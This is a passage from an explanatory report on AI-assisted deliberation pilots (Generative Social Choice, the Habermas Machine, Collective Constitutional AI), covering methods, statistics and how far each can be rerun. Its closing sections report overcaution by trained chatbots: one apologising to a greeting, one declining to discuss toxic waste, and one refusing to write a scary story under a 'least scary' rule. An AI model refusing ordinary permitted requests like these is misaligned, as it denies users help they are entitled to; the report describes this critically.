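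OpenAI generally gave outsiders access to the base model only by arrangement, so another team could not have repeated the predictions in 2023 just by opening an account.

Writing the statements was harder than predicting ratings. GPT-4's statements changed with small details of the prompt, such as the order of the participants, but varied little with *r*, the number of people a statement had to please. For large groups, the model tended to write bland statements meant to satisfy everyone.

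The team worked around this by generating several candidates in each round and keeping the one with the best predicted ratings. For some candidates, the software picked a person at random, found the five or ten people most likely to agree with them, and showed GPT-4 only that group. Four of the five final statements came from such groups. In a separate test of 50 trials, this method did better than showing the model everyone or a random five. The participants never saw the statements, so the test relied on GPT-4's own predictions of what they would like.

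The team therefore showed the finished slate to 100 new people and divided them equally among the five statements. Seventy-five people said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement above the one they were assigned.

This is a good result, but the topic made it easier to achieve. Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, which 72 of the original 100 participants had mentioned in their own answers. Since hardly anyone opposes privacy, a single good statement about it might also have pleased most people. The pilot showed that the model could write statements people agreed with, but it was a weak test of whether the slate could represent people who disagree with each other.

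### The 2024 pilot: GPT-4o and abortion

The current version of the paper reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion, a topic on which disagreement was certain. The team again surveyed 100 US residents to make the slate and 100 others to check it, this time balanced by gender and voting behaviour. They excluded several people for using a language model to write their answers, including one who had pasted in the message "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o".

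GPT-4o replaced both GPT-4 variants. As well as predicting ratings and writing statements, it summarised each person's answers and rated how well various points matched their views. Anyone replacing the model now has to replace it for all four tasks. GPT-4o was also trained on human feedback, so the earlier concern about biased predictions applies to it.

Its predictions put 86.7 per cent of pairs of ratings in the right order. For example, if one real rating was 5 and another was 2, the prediction was correct if it was higher for the first. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right. Order is the right thing to measure because the algorithm depends only on who likes a statement most. If a model predicted every rating one point too low, the algorithm would still set aside the same people.

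GPT-4o's remaining errors matter most near the cut-off. If it wrongly ranks somebody 21st instead of 20th, that person stays in the pool and may end up with a worse statement. Accuracy near the cut-off could be below 86.7 per cent, because ratings of 4 and 3 are harder to order than ratings of 6 and 0.

Three of the slate's five statements said abortion should be legal and a woman's own choice. One said it should be illegal in most cases. The last accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life and called for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. To check whether the slate was proportional, the team looked at which of five example statements each participant had rated highest, and split participants who had rated several equally high between those statements.

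| Favourite example statement | Participants | Closest statements in the slate |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements in favour of legal abortion | 59.7 | 3 |
| Abortion should be restricted to certain circumstances | 17.0 | 1 |
| Abortion should be illegal because it takes a human life | 15.0 | 1 |
| Abortion should be allowed in the first trimester but restricted afterwards | 8.3 | None |

This is close to proportional. The last group has no statement, but the guarantee doesn't entitle 8 people to one.

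The team also gave GPT-4o all 100 people's answers in a single prompt and asked it for five beliefs. Two were that abortion should be legal, two were that it should be illegal in most or all cases, and one was that it should have a time limit. This underrepresents the majority, but the comparison is a little unfair because the prompt asked for "five different beliefs", not a proportional selection. It would be fairer to tell the model that each statement has to represent 20 people.

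### PROSE: a word limit and room for error

Fixing the number of statements doesn't limit the length of a slate, and a guarantee that assumes perfect answers may not hold if the model makes mistakes. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), addresses both problems. Its program, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), needs only participants' texts and a word limit for the whole slate, with no ratings from participants.

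Each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. With 100 people and a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters and a 35-word statement needs 35. PROSE first looks for statements that people would give the top rating, trying shorter ones first. When a statement has enough supporters, PROSE adds it to the slate and sets aside as many of them as its length requires. When it finds no more, it accepts ratings one level lower and tries again. If 90 people hold one view and 10 hold the opposite, the first view should get about 90 of the 100 words.

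The new guarantee allows for errors in both queries. Predictions may be wrong by up to *β* points. For a group *S*, a word limit *x* and a rating level *ℓ*, the statement that the model writes, *α*\*, has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{sup}(\alpha^*, S, \ell - \delta) \;\ge\; \gamma \cdot \max_{c(\alpha) \le \lceil \mu x \rceil} \mathrm{sup}(\alpha, S, \ell)$$

Here *c*(*α*) is the length of a statement, and sup counts the people in the group who would rate it at the given level or higher. Suppose the limit is 40 words, the level is 5, and the errors are *γ* = 0.8, *δ* = 1 and *μ* = 0.75. If 50 people would rate the best statement of up to 30 words at 5 or higher, then at least 40 people would have to rate the model's statement at 4 or higher.

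The *μ* is there because Boehmer and colleagues found that GPT-4o often wrote fewer words than the limit allowed. This suggested that it was searching only among shorter statements, so it could miss one that needed all 40 words to gain people's support.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. A group counts as left out only if it is larger than its share of the words would require and its members' own statements score more than a certain number of points below the missing one. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other method could do much better with a model that makes the same errors.

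In practice, nobody can put reliable numbers into this guarantee. *β* has to cover every person and every statement, so a single prediction that is five points off makes *β* at least 5, however accurate the others are. This means *β* can't be worked out from an average such as 86.7 per cent. Measuring *γ* would require knowing the best statement anyone could have written.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four sets of existing texts, drawn from drug reviews and from a Polis discussion about improving a city. It beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality each time. But the people who wrote the texts do not seem to have rated the slates, so the satisfaction scores come from a model's predictions. The two earlier pilots are better evidence that people feel represented, because their participants were asked.

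### Why the proof outlasts the model

Fish and colleagues call their theoretical results "future-proof". They prove that a slate is representative if the queries are accurate. The proof doesn't depend on GPT-4 or any other particular model, so it would still hold if OpenAI retired every model the team used.

The 86.7 per cent, by contrast, measures how well GPT-4o predicted Americans' opinions on abortion in 2024. Another model, or GPT-4o on another subject, might do better or worse. Fish and colleagues expect the method to improve as models do, which is plausible for writing statements but less certain for predicting opinions. A newer model might be better at mathematics and still predict a rural conservative's opinions badly, especially if its training has biased it towards other people's views.

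Researchers can measure this again without recruiting anyone, because the team published the participants' answers from both pilots, including their ratings of the example statements. A researcher can hide one of those ratings, ask a new model to predict it from the person's other answers, and compare the prediction with the real rating. In 2023, the team did this with the base model for 600 ratings, one from each of the 100 participants for each of six statements, and the predictions were typically within one point.

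### What can be rerun

The three experiments used different models, which are easy to confuse. Boehmer and colleagues' summary of the earlier work mentions GPT-4o and then the pilot on personalised chatbots, but that pilot ran on the older GPT-4 variants.

| | Personalised chatbots, 2023 | Abortion, 2024 | PROSE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratings | GPT-4 base model | GPT-4o, no date given | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
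| Wrote statements | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4o, no date given | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| Exact rerun | No | Perhaps, until 14 January 2027 | Yes, until 14 January 2027 |

PROSE is the best candidate for an exact rerun, because Boehmer and colleagues published the code and named the model snapshot. It is worth running many times before January and saving the slates and predictions for later comparisons.

Whether the abortion pilot can be rerun exactly is less certain. In August 2024, "GPT-4o" could have meant the May snapshot, which is no longer available, or the August one, which still is. The team's code or logs might show which one the pilot used. If it was the May snapshot, an exact rerun is already impossible.

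Outsiders can't rerun the 2023 pilot exactly. OpenAI has retired GPT-4-32k, along with its other GPT-4 models from that year. The base model isn't on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so we can't tell from the list whether anyone can still use it. A substitute would have to provide the probabilities of its possible answers, or the researcher would have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

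Both pilots are otherwise easy to rerun with a substitute model, since the answers and prompts are public. The new model could write a new slate, and the researcher could check by hand whether it matches the views in the original answers, as the team did. The new statements would need new ratings, which would take only a short survey of about 100 people. That survey should also include the old slate, so that the researcher doesn't mistake a change in public opinion for a difference between the models.

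## Writing a statement for the group: the Habermas Machine

Generative Social Choice gives a group several statements, while the Habermas Machine tries to write one that everyone in the group can accept. Both use language models to write statements and predict who will like them, but Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine from its own unreleased model, Chinchilla.

### One session

The experiments put people in groups, usually of five, and gave each group about an hour to discuss three questions, such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" The model Chinchilla generated 10,000 candidate questions from 175 examples, and the researchers kept about 5,500 after checking them for safety and clarity.

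Tessler and colleagues compare the machine to a mediator who meets each side of a dispute in private before proposing terms to all of them. Participants write to the machine and never talk to each other. Whether this counts as deliberation is a question for political theory. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Palomo Hernández, examines the idea of democracy behind the machine.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
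|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Everyone has five minutes to write 10 to 200 words | Participants |
| Drafts | The machine writes 16 candidate statements from the opinions | Fine-tuned Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
| Predictions | Each participant gets a predicted ranking of the 16 | Reward model, 1.4 billion parameters |
| Simulated election | The predicted rankings decide which draft wins | Schulze rule |
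| Real election | The group rates and ranks several of these winners, and the top one goes forward | Participants and Schulze rule |
| Critiques | Everyone writes what they think of the winning statement | Participants |
| Revision | The machine drafts again, using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the group votes again | Both models and participants |
| Final choice | Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one | Participants |

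The group normally sees four statements in each real election. Each statement has already won a simulated election among 16 drafts, so the machine writes 64 drafts and discards 60 before the group reads any.

*Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the paper and its supplement, describes a session on compulsory voting. The first winning statement was mostly against compulsion and suggested that the government encourage people to vote in other ways, a suggestion no participant had made. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The suggestion may well have helped them agree, but it came from Chinchilla, and another model might have produced a different compromise or none.

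### How the reward model predicts a ranking

The reward model takes the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score. A higher score means that this participant is more likely to prefer the statement. To train the model, the researchers turned participants' real rankings into pairs. A ranking of four statements gives six pairs, because each statement is either above or below each of the others.

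The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the scores of two statements, *a* and *b*, into the probability that the participant prefers *a*:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}}$$

Here *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>* are the scores. The formula has the same form as the one for choosing between two tokens at a temperature of 1, so scores of 2 and 1 again give a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the participants' actual choices more probable. The usual penalty for each pair is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the actual choice. With these scores, the penalty is 0.31 if the participant preferred *a* and 1.31 if they preferred *b*. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

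Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula. Adding 10 to every score for one participant wouldn't change that participant's probabilities, so if a statement scores 2 for one participant and 1 for another, that doesn't show that the first participant likes it more.

The machine's predecessor treated scores as comparable between people. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, averaged the predicted scores across the group and chose the statement with the highest average. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call the assumption of comparability questionable and note that participants might gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something. The Habermas Machine therefore uses each person's scores only to rank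 the statements.

### A three-candidate election

Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the machine has three drafts. Statement A would lower the age to 16 in all elections, B would lower it in local elections only, and C would keep it at 18 and teach more politics at school. The reward model predicts these scores:

| Participant | A | B | C | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | A, B, C |
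| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | C, B, A |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | C, B, A |

The Schulze rule compares the statements two at a time. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. B would have won on average score, 0.72 to A's 0.68, because participants 4 and 5 dislike A so much.

Now suppose the model gives participant 3 a score of 1.2 for B instead of 1.0. B then beats A by three to two and still beats C, so the group receives the compromise. The scores in the original table imply only a 52 per cent chance that participant 3 prefers A to B, yet that prediction decided the result. A replacement reward model could be just as accurate overall and still pick different winners when predictions are this close.

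Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven people vote, and three rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. (With five people and three statements, a loop like this always ends in a tie.) A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze rule resolves the loop by also looking at indirect wins. A chain of wins is as strong as its weakest link, and the rule takes the strongest chain from *X* to *Y*:

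$$p(X, Y) = \max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y} \; \min_{\text{links in the chain}} \; (\text{votes for the winner of the link})$$

The strongest chain from A to C runs through B and has strength 5, while C's direct win over A has strength 4. The strongest chain from A to B is also stronger than the one from B to A, again by 5 to 4, so A wins.

One changed score can also decide this election. If A's predicted score drops below the other two for one person who ranked it first, that person's ranking becomes B, C, A. C now beats A by 5 to 2, and A beats B by only 4 to 3. B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 5, while A's chain to B has a strength of 4, so B wins.

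Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule partly because similar candidates don't split the vote under it. One model writes all 16 drafts, so several may be nearly the same. Suppose 60 people in 100 want a compromise and the ballot has two versions of it. If everyone voted only for their favourite, each version might get 30 votes and lose to a statement that 40 people want. Under the Schulze rule, the 60 people rank both versions above the third statement, so one of those versions wins.

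### What the experiments found

All the participants lived in the UK, and most came from an online recruitment platform.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time |
| Main experiments, in three cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Participants preferred the revised statement to the first 64 to 68 per cent of the time; agreement rose by 6 to 9 points |
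| Revisions with and without critiques | 245 in 50 groups | Groups ranked statements higher when the machine had used their critiques |
| Reading other people's opinions, no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose much as in the main experiments |

Only the 439 participants in the first row compared the machine with human mediators, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that all 5,734 did. Most of the others took part in different experiments or supplied training data.

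The mediators were amateurs, one picked at random from each group of six. The researchers taught them how to write a good group statement and offered a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. Tessler and colleagues call them "nonprofessional", while the online explainer calls them "untrained", which isn't quite right. The result of 56 to 44 therefore suggests that the machine writes slightly better than a motivated amateur, but it doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator. The comparison also tested only first drafts, since it had no critique round.

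The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The one-page summary at the front of the paper nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

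To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points. The average rise of about 8 points therefore equals one person switching to the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

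Reading other people's opinions had no such effect, so something about the mediation must have mattered. It may not have been the AI, because opinions also converged in the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They also checked whether the machine favoured the majority, using an embedding model to place opinions and statements on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have helped the minority. Bakker and colleagues had already tested whether the earlier version used people's opinions at all, by secretly leaving some of them out. People whose opinions were left out agreed less with the result, by about half a point on a seven-point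 scale, but rated its quality about the same.

The citizens' assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Its 200 members matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, but unlike members of a normal assembly, they heard no expert evidence. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. This analysis was exploratory, and the evidence was weak for three of the five shifts.

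### The test with Gemini 1.5 Pro

Tessler and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, could replace Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, in the prediction step. They gave Gemini the question and a participant's opinion, but no special training, and used it to predict how that participant had ranked the statements.

They tried two methods, which the explainer describes from the supplement. One was to ask Gemini for a ranking. The other was to rank the statements from most to least probable, using the probability Gemini gave each statement's wording, averaged over its tokens. Both methods predicted individual rankings and group winners better than chance, but significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model.

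Tessler, Evans and colleagues removed parts of the machine to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election, the step that relies on prediction, did most to make the statements popular. They point out that anyone could build a similar machine by prompting chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. The Gemini test suggests that such a version would often pick the wrong draft, even if it wrote good ones.

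The test put Gemini at a disadvantage, though, because the reward model had learned from thousands of rankings by similar people of statements by the same writer, while Gemini had only one opinion to work from. Ranking statements by how probable their wording is also seems a strange way to predict what people like, and according to the explainer, its failure was not surprising. The test also didn't show whether people would like the statements that Gemini writes.

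Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model. A current model may predict rankings better, and researchers can test this without recruiting anyone, because the participants' rankings are public.

The 2022 experiments are further evidence that special training matters more than size. Bakker and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of the whole system and compared it with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, given only a prompt. In a test with 224 people, groups agreed more with the small system's statements about three-quarters of the time. With the same training, the large model beat the small one, but only 59 per cent of the time. The small system had learned from statements that the large one wrote, so it might have done worse without them.

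### What Google DeepMind published

| Item | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Discussion questions | Yes, on GitHub and Zenodo |
| Human feedback for training and evaluation | Yes, on GitHub and Zenodo |
| Prompts and the 175 example questions | Yes, in the paper's supplement |
| Analysis plans, registered in advance | Yes, on the Open Science Framework |
| Chinchilla's weights | No |
| Weights of the two fine-tuned models | No |

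The paper's data statement doesn't mention code for running the machine, so anyone planning a rerun should look through the GitHub repository before writing their own. The simulated election is the easiest part to rebuild, since the Schulze rule is public and needs no model.

The data are more useful than those from most of the other pilots because they record people's choices as well as their opinions. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party guide to the files, lists one file of comparisons between candidate statements and another of final preferences. A Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons of this kind for training.

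Other researchers are using the data for different purposes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures how much readers would disagree about what the machine's statements mean in practice, using about 70 statements on each of eight topics. This analysis did not require access to the model that wrote the statements.

### What retraining would take

Without Chinchilla, a team would have to build a replica of the machine from an open-weight model, but it could still use the same training data. The original generator learned from highly rated statements from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions. Google DeepMind trained it in three rounds of roughly 5,000 examples because each new version had to write statements for the next participants to rate. Now that those ratings exist, one round might be enough.

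Bakker and colleagues went through their examples almost ten times. If a new team did the same with 5,000 examples of about 700 tokens each, it would process 35 million tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (35 \times 10^6) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{19}$$

calculations. A server with eight recent data-centre chips can perform perhaps 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second, which would make the job about 80 minutes long.

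Fitting the model into memory would be harder. Bakker and colleagues had to spread theirs over 64 processor cores, so a new team would probably have to rent several servers or train only a small part of the weights. Even with trial runs to find good settings, the computing should cost hundreds or a few thousand pounds. The reward model is 50 times smaller and would fit on a single chip.

Collecting the data was probably the main expense. The 2022 study cost about £46,000 and paid participants an average of £15 an hour. A new team could avoid most of this expense, but it would still need people to judge the replica's statements. At the same rate, hiring fifty groups of five for an hour would cost £3,750, before any platform fees.

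The team could check the reward model more cheaply. Google DeepMind kept 12 topics out of its training data to test the machine on unfamiliar subjects. By leaving out the same topics, the new team can test whether its model predicts how people ranked the statements on them. The generator is harder to check because it would be trained on statements that Chinchilla wrote, and it might copy their style without finding the same compromises.

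### What outsiders can rerun

Nobody outside Google DeepMind has ever been able to rerun the Habermas Machine exactly, because outsiders never had access to its models. The pilots that used GPT-4, by contrast, can't be rerun exactly because that model was retired. For outsiders to rerun the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind would have had to release the models or let other researchers use them. Longer notice of retirement or a promise to preserve the weights would not have helped. If Google DeepMind still has the weights, it could rerun the first drafts itself.

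Outsiders can recount the real elections exactly, because the results depend on participants' rankings and the Schulze rule. They can also recalculate how often people preferred the revised statements and how much agreement changed.

A substitute rerun could give a new model the archived opinions and compare its drafts with the original winners. To go further, the researchers would need critiques of the new drafts. A model could write these for the participants, but they might be less varied than real ones. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps the Schulze rule but has AI agents write and rank statements for their users. The agents' opinions were more alike when based on stored information about their users than when based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

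A new round would be the best test of a replacement. Each group could see one statement from a retrained machine and one from a current chatbot, as the 2023 groups saw one from the machine and one from a human mediator. With a bigger budget, the organisers could add a third statement by a professional mediator, which the original experiments did not include.

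## Training a chatbot on rules the public wrote: Collective Constitutional AI

Outsiders have never been able to use the models Anthropic trained for Collective Constitutional AI or the Habermas Machine. But the Habermas Machine wrote statements during the discussions, while Anthropic's training began only after the public had finished. American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them, the organisers edited the winning rules by hand, and Anthropic then trained a chatbot on the result. Outsiders can check most of the work done before the training, but very little of the training itself.

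### Who wrote the rules

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In trial runs without this filter, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter was much stricter, since it required people to have recently read about generative AI and talked about it at home. The participants are better described as Americans who were following the subject, and they may have been more excited or worried about AI than the general public.

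Participants had to cast 30 votes on Polis before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is an average of 38. The error doesn't affect the rules and may have come from dividing the votes by the number of statements (1,127), which gives 34.

The Collective Intelligence Project did the moderation alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant statements. It also removed requests that training on rules could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Removing these made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could now report a crime, and some people would want it to. However, anyone who restores the rejected statements now may find that they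 have few or no votes.

### Group-aware consensus

To find rules that both of Polis's opinion groups supported, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus (GAC):

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. With two groups, the score is one group's agreement rate multiplied by the other's. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does, because neither counts as agreement.

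A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. The table shows how four invented statements would have done.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | GAC | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.720 | No |
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | No |
| 99% | 74% | 0.733 | Yes |
| 95% | 40% | 0.380 | No |

Multiplying the rates stops a large group from outvoting a small one, since one low rate pulls down the whole score. But the rule can give odd results near the threshold. A statement that 85 per cent of both groups support just misses it, while one that only 75 per cent of group B support gets in if nearly all of group A support it. The Collective Dialogues team scored answers by their least supportive group, which would reverse that ranking.

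The scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement equally popular in every group needs about 85 per cent support in each to reach 0.723 if there are two groups, and about 90 per cent if there are three. If Polis had divided the same voters into three groups, most scores would have been lower, and the statements might have ranked in a different order.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length because they did not know whether the training would work on a much longer one.

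The votes are also too few to justify three decimal places. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each. If half came from each group, an agreement rate of 85 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The median score was 0.70, so the threshold was in the middle of the list, and different voters could have moved many of the statements near it to the other side.

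Most statements were not controversial. Huang and colleagues use a polarisation index that is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 85 per cent agreement, 10 per cent disagreement and 5 per cent passes. They think this suggests that public participation could bridge partisan divides. The low median may also reflect the kind of rule people were voting on, since few would object to "AI should be respectful".

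The constitution excludes the most divisive statements, including one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both were left out because the groups disagreed about them, so the constitution does not settle which should come first. The chatbot still has to answer questions about taxes or vaccination, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

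### Seventy-five principles

Two people independently split the statements into ideas, and three people independently merged the duplicates. Each time, they resolved disagreements by discussion. They then turned the results into instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles alongside the company's 58. The researchers estimated that the two sets shared about half their concepts. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe good behaviour rather than behaviour to avoid.

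Some of the overlap came from the organisers, who started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 ended up in the public's constitution, almost word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine were inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

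One of them calls for respect for "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". Anthropic uses it as an example of a public principle that resembles one of its own, but the resemblance is to be expected and isn't evidence that the public and the company arrived at it independently. Participants did vote for the principle, so it belongs in their constitution.

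### Recounting the vote

Huang and colleagues say their GitHub repository contains the anonymised votes and the notebook they used to create the constitution. An outsider should therefore be able to recalculate every GAC score, and to test which rules would be added or dropped with three groups instead of two, or with a threshold of 0.70.

A computer can't repeat the editing exactly, but three new people could merge the same statements and compare their list with the original. The paper's appendix makes this easier by showing most of the merges, but it has at least one mistake. It pairs the principle on accepting people of different races, ages and religions with two statements about asking users for clarification, which belong to another principle. Readers have to look in the data to find what participants wrote about diversity.

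The public's half of the project is therefore among the easiest of all the pilots to check. Outsiders have to trust only that the published data are complete, and they can use the full list of statements to review whether the organisers moderated fairly.

### How Constitutional AI training works

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model to follow a written list of principles. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and another model, the grader, picks the answer that better fits a given principle.

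Suppose the prompt is "Was the moon landing faked?" One answer explains the evidence that the landing was real, and the other declines to take a view. One of the public's principles is to choose the response "most grounded in facts", so the grader would probably choose the explanation. Anthropic's list has a principle against implying that the AI has "preferences, feelings, opinions", so a grader applying that principle might choose the refusal.

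Anthropic trains a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on the grader's choices over many prompts and on people's judgements of which answers are more helpful. It then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A public rule therefore affects the chatbot only through how the grader applies it and how well the reward model reproduces the grader's choices, and the rule can lose some of its meaning at either step.

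Huang and colleagues followed the method exactly as Anthropic described it in 2022. In that version, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers. The published principles are all worded for comparing two answers, so an outsider would have to find out what instructions the first stage used.

The researchers had to balance two kinds of training data. In simplified form, the reward model minimises

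$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + w \, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each *L* measures how badly the model predicts one kind of choice, and *w* is the weight on harmlessness. Harmlessness counted for too much in the first attempts. When someone typed "hey", the chatbot apologised for its previous responses, which it called "inappropriate and harmful". The researchers lowered the weight until human evaluations showed a better balance, but they don't publish the value they chose. A rerun with the same rules and a different weight could produce a noticeably different chatbot.

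### The Public and Standard models

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller and faster product at the time. It trained the "Public" model on the public's constitution and the "Standard" model on its own. Everything else was the same, including the prompts. Huang and colleagues later thought using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because Anthropic had not chosen them with the public's rules in mind. If hardly any prompts concern disability, for example, a rule about disability has little chance to affect the training.

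This design doesn't show which part of a constitution caused a difference between the models. The public's list has more principles, and most of them are shorter. Any change of wording can also slightly alter the course of training. To separate the effect of the public's ideas from such chance effects, the researchers would have had to train several models on each constitution, with different random seeds.

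The table gives the main scores. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess. For the Elo scores, people talked to two models at once and chose between their answers, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Claude Instant 1.2 is set at zero for both Elo scores.

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
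| MMLU, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmfulness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Training on the public's rules did not make the model measurably less capable or less helpful. The last row is harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its table labels the row "Harmfulness", as above, which would make the Standard model slightly more harmful. Its text labels the same numbers "harmlessness", which would reverse the result, and then concludes that people found the Standard model more "helpful".

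The difference is small either way. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that raters choose a model with a lead of *d* points is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 22 points means about 53 choices out of 100. Huang and colleagues call this "only just statistically significant" in the paper, while their 2023 blog post reports no significant difference.

### Lower bias

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes whose questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a model might be told that a wheelchair user and a cyclist applied for a job, then asked which was unqualified. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions tested, and less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 on six.

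The improvement was greatest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. The Public model may also have declined to choose more often, which would improve its score on all nine dimensions because declining is the right answer. That would not explain why disability improved more than most of the others, so both explanations may be partly true.

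OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to political survey questions with those of Americans, provides some evidence of this reluctance. Across the political spectrum, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to people's answers than the Standard model's were. Huang and colleagues think the Public model refused to give an opinion more often. That is consistent with what the Americans who wrote its rules had asked for, which was an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics.

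### Did the chatbot follow the rules?

None of these tests measures whether the Public model followed its constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure this. They print both models' answers to prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences. These examples show how the models can answer, but not how often they answer that way.

Some of the Public model's answers fit the public's rules well. Its answer about the moon landings explained why they were real, while the Standard model's answer was that it had no view. When asked whether companies should be allowed to dump toxic waste into rivers, the Public model answered that this would harm people and the environment, and the Standard model declined to discuss it.

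Other answers show how a short rule can go wrong. One of the public's principles reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused to write one. The participants who supported this rule probably wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten people, and few of them likely wanted to ban horror stories.

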